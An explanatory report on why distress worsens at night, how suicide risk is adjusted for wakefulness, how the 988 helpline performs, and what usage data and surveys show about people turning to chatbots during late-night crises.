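# Chatbots in Nighttime Crises and Acute Distress

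## Why distress is worse at night and help is harder to reach

Someone who wakes at 3 a.m. with a pounding heart, or who has lain awake for hours and started to think about dying, has few people to talk to. Friends are asleep and the therapist's office is closed. A chatbot replies within seconds and keeps replying for as long as the person types. A growing number of people use chatbots to talk about panic, grief, sleeplessness and thoughts of suicide, some of them in the middle of the night.

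A mental health crisis is a moment when distress overwhelms a person's usual ability to cope, with or without suicidal thoughts. Acute distress is a wider term for current, intense fear, despair or agitation, including states that fall short of a crisis, such as a panic attack that passes in twenty minutes. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when the person thinks of acting. Surveys often don't separate the two. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, has a single item covering both thoughts of being better off dead and thoughts of hurting oneself. "Late night" means roughly 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. local time, though researchers define it differently.

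People turn to three kinds of chatbots. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, is a conversational AI built for any task. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or character. A therapy chatbot is built and offered for mental health support.

Anyone in danger now can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or call the local emergency number anywhere.

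### The Mind after Midnight hypothesis

Bu, Bone and Fancourt (2025), in *Will things feel better in the morning?*, analysed about 900,000 survey responses from 49,218 adults in England and found that people reported the best mental health early in the morning and the worst around midnight. Depression and anxiety scores differed between those times by only a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual spread between people) at most, and loneliness hardly changed. The questions asked about the past week, so part of the difference presumably came from how people judged that week at different hours. The analysis excluded midnight to 6 a.m., the hours that matter most here, because too few people responded then.

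A bolder claim about those hours comes from Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2022), in *The Mind After Midnight*. The circadian system, the body's internal clock, prepares the brain for activity by day and for sleep by night. A person who is awake during this "biological night" is therefore thinking with a brain set up for sleep, and usually a tired one. Tubbs and colleagues propose that trouble then builds in a chain:

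1. Positive feeling drops to its lowest point, between about 1 and 4 a.m., while negative feeling peaks.
2. Low mood narrows attention onto neutral or unpleasant things, and an overactive amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, lends them more weight than they deserve.
3. The reward system expects too much from risky acts and reacts too little to loss.
4. The prefrontal cortex, which normally checks impulses and takes the long view, is too fatigued to correct any of this, and thinking starts to circle around fear and hopelessness.

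One example is a college student with insomnia who lies awake going over past relationships and begins to judge all relationships by a few bad memories. Suicide, unthinkable to the student during the day, begins to seem like an escape, and nobody else is awake to intervene.

The part about mood has the best support, though the evidence is stronger for a loss of positive feeling than for a rise in negative feeling. *Contrasting Effects of Sleep Restriction, Total Sleep Deprivation, and Sleep Timing* (Groeger, Lo and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which 34 healthy volunteers lived on a 28-hour day for a week. The body clock cannot adjust to a day that long, so the volunteers were awake at every point of its cycle, which lets researchers separate the effect of the clock from the effect of being awake too long. When sleep fell at the wrong time for the body clock, every positive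 mood declined. Hostility and general negative feeling rose, but earlier analyses of the same data with a coarser measure had found no change in negative feeling.

Alertness falls at night. Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, kept 13 healthy young adults awake for 39 hours in dim, unchanging conditions and tested them every two hours. Lapses of attention rose significantly after 19.5 hours awake, which is 2:30 a.m. for someone who got up at 7 a.m. But the task measured only vigilance, by having people press a button when a signal appeared. It did not test the hypothesis's claim that attention drifts toward threat and gloom.

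The same volunteers also played a game in which each pump of an on-screen balloon earns money but raises the chance that the balloon bursts and the money is lost. They took the most risk around midday, before losing any sleep, and the least after 29.5 hours awake. The money was imaginary and the group was small, so this result doesn't rule out that night makes people more reckless. Similarly, *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity* reports two experiments in which night-time testing left most measures of decision making unchanged, although people made more impatient choices about medium-sized sums of money. The claim that being awake at night impairs judgement about risk looks like the weakest part of the explanation, at least for healthy people playing games.

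One small study, *Suicidal Ideation, Cognitive Control, and Sleep in Veterans* (Brown, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), tested the idea in 32 veterans with recent suicidal thoughts who were in residential treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In diaries kept over 28 days, they reported their strongest urges at 10 and 11 p.m. and between 1 and 4 a.m. more often than normal waking hours would predict. More time awake at night was also linked to stronger urges the next day, though the link was slight and varied widely between veterans. Loss of self-control was expected to explain this link, but self-reported impulsive behaviour accounted for only 7% of it, and the other two measures of control for almost none.

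Tubbs and colleagues wrote in 2022 that every part of their hypothesis still needed testing. Much of their evidence on judgement came from people tested in the daytime after a sleepless night, which is not the same as being awake at 3 a.m.

### Counting deaths per waking person

Most suicides happen by day, which seems at first to contradict the idea that distress is worse at night. Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Risk for Suicide and Homicide Peaks at Night*, examined 78,647 suicides between 2003 and 2017 from a federal database that covered 35 US states by the end of the period. The count peaked at noon. There were 24,573 deaths between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., and 14,833 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., about 19% of the total.

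Only a person who is awake can act, however, and at 3 a.m. hardly anyone is. The wakefulness adjustment corrects for this by comparing an hour's share of deaths with its share of waking time:

**ratio for an hour = (suicides in that hour ÷ all suicides) ÷ (waking person-hours in that hour ÷ all waking person-hours)**

A waking person-hour is one person awake for one hour. In an invented example, 4% of all suicides occur in the hour after 3 a.m., and that hour contains 0.8% of the time the population spends awake. The risk per waking person is then 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 times the average. The raw count doesn't stand out, because 4% is slightly less than the hour's even share of the day (one twenty-fourth, or 4.2%). The fivefold figure comes entirely from the denominator, so it can only be as accurate as the estimate of who was awake.

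Perlis, Grandner and colleagues (2016), in *Nocturnal Wakefulness as a Previously Unrecognized Risk Factor for Suicide*, made this calculation with deaths from 2003 to 2010, taking waking hours from the American Time Use Survey, in which a national sample of adults accounts for a full day. Suicides between midnight and 6 a.m. were 3.6 times as frequent as chance would predict, with the highest rate between 2 and 3 a.m. In the larger 2024 analysis, Tubbs and colleagues used a regression that compares each hour's rate with the average across all twenty-four. Risk reached 5.3 times the average at 2 a.m. before they accounted for differences in age, sex and other characteristics, and 5.2 times at 3 a.m. afterwards. (Their text renders the second figure as "520% greater", but 5.2 times the average is 420% greater.)

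The nighttime rise was about three times as large among people aged 15 to 24 as among those aged 45 to 54. It was also more than twice as large among people with at least 80 mg of alcohol per decilitre of blood, the usual American drink-driving limit, as among those with none, but this comparison is uncertain because alcohol results were missing for half the deaths. People recorded as depressed or as having attempted suicide before showed no extra rise at night, which fits poorly with a theory based on mood. However, the database sometimes recorded missing information as "no", which could have hidden a real difference.

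In the United States, the raw count of suicides does not peak at night, but the rate per waking person does. In Japan, the raw count for men did peak between midnight and 3 a.m., according to four decades of data cited in a 2022 review by Tubbs and colleagues. Attempts follow a different pattern from deaths, with several studies summarised in *Suicidality and mood* finding them most frequent in the evening and at night.

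### Awake because ill, or ill because awake

A weakness of the adjustment is that the time-use survey describes the general population, and suicidal people sleep worse. If more of them are awake at 3 a.m. than the survey implies, the denominator is too small and the ratio too big. In the invented example, if people at risk spent 1.6% of their waking time in that hour instead of 0.8%, the ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5.

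Survey data give a rough idea of how large the error might be. In *Nocturnal and Morning Wakefulness Are Differentially Associated With Suicidal Ideation*, Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) used the reported bedtimes and rising times of 10,166 American adults. Those with recent suicidal thoughts were up for an average of 1.11 hours between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., about 40% longer than the 0.79 hours for everyone else. Dividing a fivefold risk by 1.4 gives a risk about 3.6 times as high, which is still a large excess. The true correction could well be bigger, since bedtimes and rising times don't capture time spent lying awake in bed.

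Depression and anxiety keep people awake and also lead to suicidal thoughts, so being awake at night could be linked to suicidal thoughts without causing them. In the 2021 survey data, each extra hour awake at night was associated with 16% higher odds of suicidal thoughts. The link remained after Tubbs and colleagues adjusted for age, income-related factors such as employment and education, and signs of sleep disorder, but disappeared when they adjusted for the severity of depression.

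This result has two possible explanations. Depression may cause both the sleeplessness and the thoughts. Or nights awake may deepen depression, which then contributes to the thoughts, in which case adjusting for depression removes the effect being studied. A survey that questions each person only once cannot show which explanation is right.

Studies that follow people over time help a little. *Sleep problems, decision-making, and suicide attempts during adolescence*, a British birth-cohort study, found that adolescents who woke more often in the night at 14 had somewhat higher odds of a reported suicide attempt by 17, even after the researchers accounted for a range of other difficulties. The link among the veterans also held after Brown and colleagues adjusted for how depressed each veteran had been at the start. But in *Associations of sleep duration and sleep-timing patterns with depressive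 mood*, Korean adolescents who habitually slept late had lower odds of a suicide attempt than early sleepers, so keeping late hours is evidently not dangerous in itself. If the night adds risk, it probably does so for people who are awake against their will or already in distress.

Another possible explanation is that fewer people are available to help at night. A teenager may come to harm at 3 a.m. because their parents are asleep, and an adult because there is nobody to call. Tubbs and colleagues (2024) mention this explanation alongside the biological one, but their data cannot separate the two. Which is right may matter less to the person lying awake than whether they can reach someone.

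### Who answers at 3 a.m.

A friend or relative might answer a call, but the person may be reluctant to wake them. Some clinics keep a clinician on call, usually for existing patients. Emergency departments stay open all night and can keep someone safe, but traveling there and waiting, often for a long time, is hard for someone who is frightened and unsure whether the problem is serious enough.

That leaves helplines, where people answer calls, texts or chats from those in crisis. The largest American one is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres that runs day and night. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the lifeline routes each contact. The person first picks a service from a menu. The system then sends the contact to a centre in the person's state, because local counsellors know the local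 clinics and mobile crisis teams. If nobody there answers in time, the contact goes to a national backup centre. The backup centres work only in English, so Spanish speakers stay in the queue however long it takes.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system finds a local centre | Approximate location | Phone's area code | Zip code the person enters |
| Moves to national backup after | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
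| Share answered, July 2022 to September 2025 | Rose from 83% to 90% | Between 82% and 100% | Between 70% and 99% |
| Average wait, by month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

A call usually reaches a person in about half a minute, and some states are faster. Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026) gives an average of 17 seconds for June 2026, with 93% of calls answered inside the state. The share of calls answered also varies by state, from 57% to 100% in September 2025. Some of the unanswered callers will have changed their minds and hung up.

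Texts and chats are less dependable than calls, and a person may well choose them when others are asleep in the next room. In June and July 2024, a surge in volume pushed waits up sharply. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026), which covers a second GAO review, reports that call waits held steady through fiscal 2025 while text and chat waits again varied widely.

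Help is harder to reach at night partly because of staffing. Some states do not staff local text and chat around the clock, so contacts during unstaffed hours go to a backup counsellor who knows less about nearby services. Officials in five of the eleven states and territories that GAO interviewed described trouble recruiting and keeping staff, citing the round-the-clock hours among the reasons. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*, about three in four call centres reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey. These figures do not show the wait at 3 a.m., because they are averages over whole months and can hide long waits before dawn.

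Not every country has a helpline that is open all night. The scoping review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* includes Lebanon's national helpline, which operated for 18.5 hours a day. *Adult female callers' characteristics and mental health status* reports that women in Hangzhou, China, with severe depression or suicidal thoughts called more often by day, but late-night callers had about 5.3 times the risk of high-risk behaviour of daytime callers. The American death records show a similar pattern, with higher numbers by day but greater risk at night. A helpline that cut its night shift because few people called would be closing when callers are at greater risk.

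Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they had called one of twelve American crisis centres in 2020 and 2021. Nearly all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done a little or a lot to stop them from killing themselves. But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

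These are opinions from a favourable sample. Counsellors invited people only at the end of a completed call and excluded anyone who needed emergency services, so the sample leaves out callers who hung up in frustration and those in the gravest danger. There was also no comparison group, and some people would have got through the night without calling.

Callers who felt that the counsellor listened, worked through the problem with them and took their safety seriously rated the call as more effective and were less likely to have suicidal thoughts afterwards. Receiving a referral to mental health care made no measurable difference to any outcome. This may be partly because many callers don't act on referrals. The systematic review *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes an older study in which only 41.9% of the 654 callers whom counsellors had referred to health care followed through.

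*Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 1,656 high-risk young callers to a Chinese hotline and found that 16.8% went on to a suicidal act within a year. The study had no comparison group of similar young people who never called, so this figure cannot show whether the hotline lowered the risk. Randomised trials could show this, but the systematic review describes only two trials of crisis lines.

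The most hopeful evidence comes from national death rates. A research letter in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026 compared suicides among young Americans after the launch of 988 with the number that earlier trends predicted. The Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline* reports that the rate over two and a half years was 11% below projection and fell furthest in states that answered more 988 calls. Shastri's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* puts the difference at nearly 4,400 fewer deaths. The link with answered calls suggests that the timing was not just a coincidence, though states that built up their helplines may have improved other mental health services at the same time. In Fortune's *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* (2026), Jill Harkavy-Friedman, who leads research at the American Foundation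 for Suicide Prevention, called the findings "very heartening" and said she wanted other researchers to replicate them.

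## How much chatbot use happens at night, and what it is about

Chatbot companies could use message timestamps to count distressed conversations hour by hour, but almost no one has published such a count. Microsoft and Anthropic report which topics people favour at different hours, OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of suicidal intent in a week, and researchers have released session times from a few smaller services. From this evidence, it is fairly clear that feelings, sleep and the big questions of life make up a larger share of chatbot use at night than by day. The total number of these conversations probably isn't higher in the small hours.

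### What people talk about after dark

The largest dataset comes from Microsoft. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 37.5 million conversations with Copilot, a random sample of about 144,000 a day between 7 January and 25 September 2025. The researchers left out anyone signed in to a company or school account. Software sorted the conversations into 30 topics without any human reading them, and the researchers ranked the topics for each hour of the day.

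"Religion and Philosophy" rose in the topic ranking late at night and stayed higher until dawn. In June, but not in July, it reached the top ten on phones, and "Personal Growth and Wellness", which includes mental health, reached the top ten on desktop computers. Health was the leading topic on phones at every hour.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people ask the big questions at night partly because nobody else is awake to hear them. They may be right, but the category doesn't separate people who are frightened of dying from students writing essays on Kant. The rankings also don't show how common a topic is. A topic can move from twelfth place to eighth just because fewer people are asking about other topics, such as spreadsheets, and eighth place could mean 1% of conversations or 5%.

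*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a second Microsoft study, does give percentages. It covers more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026 on the topic "Health and Fitness", about 22% of them from the United States. Software sorted the conversations by what the user wanted, and 3.9% fell under emotional wellbeing, which includes coping and managing stress.

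Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah report in *Health Check* that this share was highest at night, at 5.2%, about one and a half times the 3.4% they found for mornings and daytime. The evening figure was 4.3%. Questions about symptoms also made up more of the total at night. Microsoft does not say which hours it counts as night.

Most of these conversations don't sound like emergencies. The largest group, 30.5%, came from people trying to understand an emotional or behavioural problem of their own. Another 13.4% wanted routines for handling stress, and 11.5% wanted to help a child, friend or relative. The group closest to acute distress, people seeking support for something they were going through at the time, made up 12.2% of these conversations, or roughly one in 200 of all the health conversations. The study doesn't break these groups down by hour, so the extra conversations at night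 could involve acute distress or ordinary concerns.

The study probably also misses a lot of distress. Microsoft's topic list puts mental health under "Personal Growth and Wellness", but the health study sampled only "Health and Fitness". A message to Copilot about despair after a break-up may therefore not be in the sample. A 3 a.m. question about a racing heart would probably count as a symptom question, even if the cause was panic.

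Part of the night-time rise may come from phones, because people switch to them at night and Tolmachev and colleagues found emotional wellbeing conversations 75% more common on phones than on desktops. But only an enormous switch could explain the whole rise. If a fifth of health conversations took place on phones by day and all of them did at night, that alone would raise the emotional share by about 52%, close to the rise Microsoft reported. The real switch was presumably smaller, so some of the rise must reflect a change in what people ask about.

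Hourly data from Claude show a similar pattern. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared how often people made various requests at each hour, local time, with the average for the whole day. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. This finding has the same weakness as Microsoft's. Few people ask for help with business emails or recipes at that hour, so a modest number of sleepless users can make up an unusually large share of the traffic. Emotional support made up a larger share of conversations at weekends, when personal use as a whole rose from about 35% to just under 50%.

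### A rising share is not a rising count

An invented example shows how far apart the possible measures can be. Only the two percentages in it come from Microsoft.

| | 2 p.m. | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations in the hour | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share about emotional wellbeing | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Conversations about emotional wellbeing | 340 | 104 |
| Users awake | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Emotional conversations per 100,000 users awake | 34 | 104 |

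Between afternoon and night, the share rises by half, the count falls by more than two thirds, and the rate per waking person triples. The count would matter to a company deciding how many human reviewers to schedule at night. The rate is a better measure of how hard the night is for people who are awake, for the same reason that adjusting for wakefulness changes the apparent pattern of suicide deaths. Given Microsoft's percentages, there would be more emotional conversations per hour at night than during the day only if the total number of health conversations stayed above 65% of its daytime level. Microsoft hasn't published that total.

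The best source for hourly counts of sad messages is an older study, *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* (Chin, Song and colleagues, 2023). It examined messages that people sent between 2016 and 2020 to SimSimi, a small-talk chatbot that picked its replies from a database written by its users. The researchers searched for words such as "sad", "depress" and "hate myself". For the hourly analysis, they took one message each from 21,156 users in Canada, the UK and the US and another 21,156 in Malaysia and the Philippines.

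These messages were more common late at night than during the day, but they peaked in the evening, between 7 and 8 p.m. among Western users and between 9 and 10 p.m. among Eastern users. In the Eastern countries, they also stayed more frequent from late night until dawn. Chin and colleagues link the timing to bedtime, which is later in Malaysia than in the Western countries.

The word search was crude, since "sad" can describe a film. The researchers also matched each country to a standard time zone, which must make the recorded hours less accurate in countries as wide as the US and Canada. SimSimi was a very different product from ChatGPT. As with the suicide deaths, the raw count does not measure how great the need is per waking person.

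General personal use of today's assistants seems to follow a similar daily pattern. Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in chatbot answers, sampled 100,000 conversations each from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between July 2025 and June 2026. Work conversations dropped off overnight, while personal ones were spread more evenly. On ChatGPT, personal use was furthest ahead of work use at 9 p.m. on weekdays. On Claude, personal use had its largest weekend lead at 5 a.m., though that lead was tiny. People under 29 used the assistants latest in the day.

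Profound's sample comes from a panel, and about 70% of it is from desktops, so it underrepresents phone use in bed. Profound also sorted conversations only by whether they were for work and by broad subject, so a conversation about planning a holiday and one with a person in despair both count as personal use.

### How much use happens outside office hours

Companies and researchers often point out that people use chatbots when clinics are closed. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in 10 health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time. Clinics are closed for most of the week, so this figure doesn't by itself show a strong preference for the evening and night.

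If clinics are open nine hours a day from Monday to Friday, they are open for 45 of the week's 168 hours. If messages were sent at random times throughout the week, day and night, 73% (123 ÷ 168) would fall outside clinic hours, slightly more than OpenAI's 70%. OpenAI doesn't say how it treated weekends. If Saturday and Sunday count as clinic days, the open hours rise to 63 and the random share falls to 62.5%, a little below OpenAI's figure.

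People don't send messages while asleep, so a fairer comparison uses only waking hours. If a person slept from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. every night and used ChatGPT evenly through the remaining 112 hours of the week, about 60% of the use would fall outside weekday clinic hours, or 44% if clinics also opened at weekends. On either reading, people ask ChatGPT about health somewhat more when clinics are closed than even use would predict. The extra use could easily come from evenings and Sunday afternoons, since "outside clinic hours" includes 6 p.m. on a Tuesday. The figure also covers every kind of health question, from rashes to insurance.

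*Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) gives more detail about nighttime use of a therapy chatbot. It covers 59,602 sessions by 5,082 paying American users of an app called Mental between October 2024 and March 2026. The app is intended mainly for men, and its chatbot draws on several kinds of talking therapy. Of the users who stated their sex, 79% were male. Of the users who answered a question about distress, two thirds chose one of the two highest levels. The question was the app's own, and nobody has checked it against a clinical scale.

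Late night, from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., accounted for 19.2% of sessions. Those seven hours make up 29% of the day, so the app was used less than average at night. Over the whole study, each late-night hour had about 1,600 sessions on average, compared with about 3,400 for each hour between 5 and 10 p.m. McAlister and colleagues emphasise that 62.4% of sessions took place outside 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. But those hours make up 76% of the week, so the app was busier per hour during weekday working hours than during the rest of the week.

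People use human support at similar times. In *Use of Digital Peer Support for Employee Well-Being*, Sedaghati, Stetsenko and colleagues (2026) analysed 24,818 chats on Supportiv, the service they work for, which puts employees into small groups with a trained human moderator at any hour. About 68% of sessions fell outside business hours. After-hours chats lasted 19% longer, and a language model scored their openings slightly higher for depression and loneliness and slightly lower for stress. These mood differences were under two percentage points, too small to suggest that people who use the service after hours are a very different group.

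| | Reported share | If use were even around the clock | If use were even over waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT health conversations outside clinic hours, clinics closed at weekends | 70% | 73% | 60% |
| The same, clinics open at weekends | 70% | 62.5% | 44% |
| Mental sessions outside weekday business hours | 62.4% | 76% | 64% |
| Supportiv sessions outside business hours, assuming a 40-hour week | 68% | 76% | 64% |
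| Mental sessions between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 19.2% | 29% | about 11% |

The last row replaces the fixed bedtime with 0.79 hours, the average time Tubbs and colleagues found that adults without recent suicidal thoughts were awake between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. If everyone was also awake from 10 to 11 p.m., which is a generous assumption, and people are awake for 16 hours a day, late night makes up 1.79 ÷ 16, or about 11%, of their waking time. Mental's 19.2% is 1.7 times as much. Using the average of 1.11 hours for adults who had such thoughts, it is 1.5 times as much.

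So people who are awake late at night seem to use Mental more than people who are awake by day, even though fewer sessions happen at night. The estimate is fragile. The excess would disappear if Mental's users were awake for about two hours on average between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., which is plausible for distressed people who sleep badly. The survey also missed time awake in bed, when someone might reach for a phone. McAlister and colleagues don't explain how they handled America's time zones, which could shift some sessions from one part of the day to another.

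Some people also used the chatbot much more than others. Nearly a third of users tried it only once, and a quarter had ten or more sessions. A fairly small number of people who return night after night could therefore account for much of the late-night total. The paper doesn't report how many different people used the app at night or what they talked about then. Users rated their sessions about equally at all hours, 4.5 out of 5 on average, but they left no rating after 42% of sessions.

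A study of students appears to show a much stronger preference for the night. For *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (2026), Pinna, Galletta and colleagues recruited students through the counselling office of a Swiss university and gave them a support chatbot for two or four weeks. The 20 students who used it enough to be included in the analysis had 286 exchanges with it. They averaged 17.5 exchanges between 10 p.m. and 9 a.m. and 4.6 during the rest of the day.

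These averages cannot cover all 20 students, because 20 × 17.5 is 350, which is more than the total number of exchanges. They presumably include only students who used the chatbot in those hours, so one or two talkative users could account for much of the gap. One time band contains a single student. The "night" also runs until 9 a.m., long after many people get up.

Pinna and colleagues excluded anyone who reported thoughts of self-harm or scored above 20 on the PHQ-9, and the counsellors didn't offer the app to students they thought were at high risk. The study therefore can't show what people do in a crisis, though it can show that some students like to talk to a chatbot late in the evening or early in the morning. Pinna and colleagues also note that earlier research on mental health chatbots in the general population found more use during working hours.

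### How many people in crisis talk to a chatbot

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) is the source of the most widely quoted number, an estimate that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The first estimate includes anyone who explicitly expresses suicidal intent during the week, even if the rest of their messages are about other things, while the second is a share of all messages.

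OpenAI made similar estimates for other kinds of trouble:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One person can appear in several rows, so the figures don't add up to a total number of people in trouble.

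To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like, had outside mental health experts review them, and used an automated system to look for the signs in real conversations. It warns that conversations showing these signs are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

For example, if 1,000 out of a million weekly users express suicidal intent, the true share is 0.1%. A detector that finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users would count 1,899 people, or 0.19%, because 999 of those flagged would be false alarms. A detector that raised no false alarms but found only half of the real cases would give 0.05%. OpenAI's post doesn't include the error rates behind its prevalence estimates, so the true share could be higher or lower than 0.15%.

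The definition is also narrow. A person who wishes to be dead but has no plan, or who only hints at it, may not count among the 0.15% of users. Someone having a panic attack or lying awake terrified of death would not count unless they also wrote about suicide. The share of users in acute distress, rather than suicidal danger, must be larger, but OpenAI hasn't estimated it.

OpenAI reported 800 million regular ChatGPT users in January 2026, and 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million by the end of February. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the older percentage to the newer user count to get more than 1.35 million people a week. That assumes the percentage stayed the same while ChatGPT grew and OpenAI changed how it responds to distress. NPR was still using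 the October 2025 estimate in August 2026, and there doesn't seem to be a newer one. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because some people will be counted in more than one week.

Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations on Claude.ai were "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which emotional or psychological needs lead someone to seek, for example, counselling, coaching or relationship advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Many people who have affective conversations are not close to a crisis. Microsoft's 3.9% for emotional wellbeing is a share of health conversations alone, so the two numbers shouldn't be compared directly.

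Claude also has a system that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with sources of human help. Anthropic describes how this works but doesn't report how often the banner appears, which would be the nearest equivalent to OpenAI's estimate.

Surveys give much larger figures than these logs. NPR cites a survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, in which three in 10 American adults said they used digital tools for their mental health. Those tools include apps other than chatbots, so the share who use chatbots must be somewhat smaller. NPR also cites a 2026 study in JAMA Pediatrics that put the figure at up to one in five teenagers and young adults. OpenAI's own survey found that three in five American adults had used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the previous three months, but that includes uses such as decoding a medical bill or checking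 a symptom.

These figures are compatible with the low percentages in the logs. A survey counts someone who has ever turned to a chatbot for support, or has done so recently, as one user. In the logs, the same person might have two conversations about grief and several hundred about work, cooking and travel. Turning to a chatbot for support can therefore be common among people but make up a small share of conversations.

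No company appears to have published its crisis conversations by hour. OpenAI gives its crisis estimate only by the week. Microsoft reports hourly patterns, but its emotional wellbeing category combines people in immediate trouble with people who want a better routine for stress. Anthropic can track requests by the hour and has shown when people ask for help with sleep. To show whether crises are more common among people awake at night, a company would need to publish how many people it flags as being in crisis in each local hour and how many are using the chatbot then. Dividing the first number by the second would avoid having to guess from a national survey who was awake.

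## Why people in crisis choose a chatbot, and what they do afterwards

Usage logs record what people type and when, but not why they chose a chatbot over a friend or what they did afterwards. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked about both in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*. They collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. They also interviewed 16 mental health experts, six of them clinicians and ten advocates for groups such as students or rural communities. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

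### Fifty-three accounts of a crisis

The respondents were recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, in May and June 2025. Each described the most memorable time they had used a chatbot in a crisis. The survey took about 45 minutes, and respondents received a $50 gift card. About 70% were 35 or younger, a third had household incomes below $30,000, and two thirds had used ChatGPT in the crisis they described. Three researchers divided each account into four steps: what set off the crisis, why the person chose a chatbot, what they did in the conversation, and what they did next.

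Trouble involving someone close set off 40% of the crises. One respondent had discovered a partner's infidelity, and another had just fought with their family. Trouble like this can rule out the person someone would normally call. A respondent whose only support was a boyfriend wrote, "It was him I was having problems with, so I turned to AI." In another 28% of accounts, an existing condition had worsened, such as depression that deepened despite medication, and 25% described life in general becoming too much. Only four people (8%) wrote that they were actively suicidal at the time, so the findings apply more to acute distress and less dangerous crises than to times when someone is closest to suicide.

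Among respondents, 33% chose a chatbot because they feared that people would judge them, 32% because they had no professional or friend they could reach at that moment, and 26% because they didn't want to be a burden. Some of those who couldn't reach anyone had a regular therapist, but as one clinician pointed out, crises also happen outside office hours. One respondent, who lived somewhere homophobic, was in distress about being LGBTQ+ and couldn't confide in family or friends without coming out. Another wanted "to speak to something that doesn't have to hold a burden".

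Once in the conversation, 44% vented about their feelings. Another 19% asked for advice, including one person who discussed with ChatGPT whether to end a friendship, then asked for help writing the message. A further 11% wanted facts. One of them, who had health anxiety and whose heart rate had reached 200, asked when to go to hospital. An interviewee who runs a support group for people with obsessive compulsive disorder warned that answering such questions can feed reassurance seeking, in which a person repeatedly asks whether something they fear is true.

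Afterwards, 60% of respondents took what Ajmani and colleagues call an evidence-based positive action, meaning a step backed by research on crisis support from people rather than chatbots. That 60% is made up of 22% who used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% who sought professional care, and 18% who talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep. The paper doesn't report what the remaining quarter did.

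Nobody reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent, frustrated by the repeated suggestion, eventually gave up and went to bed. Another, who called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge", was desperate at the start of the conversation but calmed down and phoned their regular therapist in the morning. Accounts like this led Ajmani and colleagues to propose "bridge conversations", which prepare a user to contact a person.

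### How much weight the accounts can bear

The 60% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because doing a breathing exercise counts the same as calling a therapist. Only 38% contacted another person. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have done the same without a chatbot. The respondent who phoned a therapist in the morning already had one and might have called anyway.

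Ajmani and colleagues rank sleep below the positive actions, which may undervalue it. Falling asleep could be the best available outcome for someone awake and despairing at 3 a.m. But the category also includes the respondent who went to bed frustrated, so we can't count sleep as a success without knowing how people felt when they stopped chatting.

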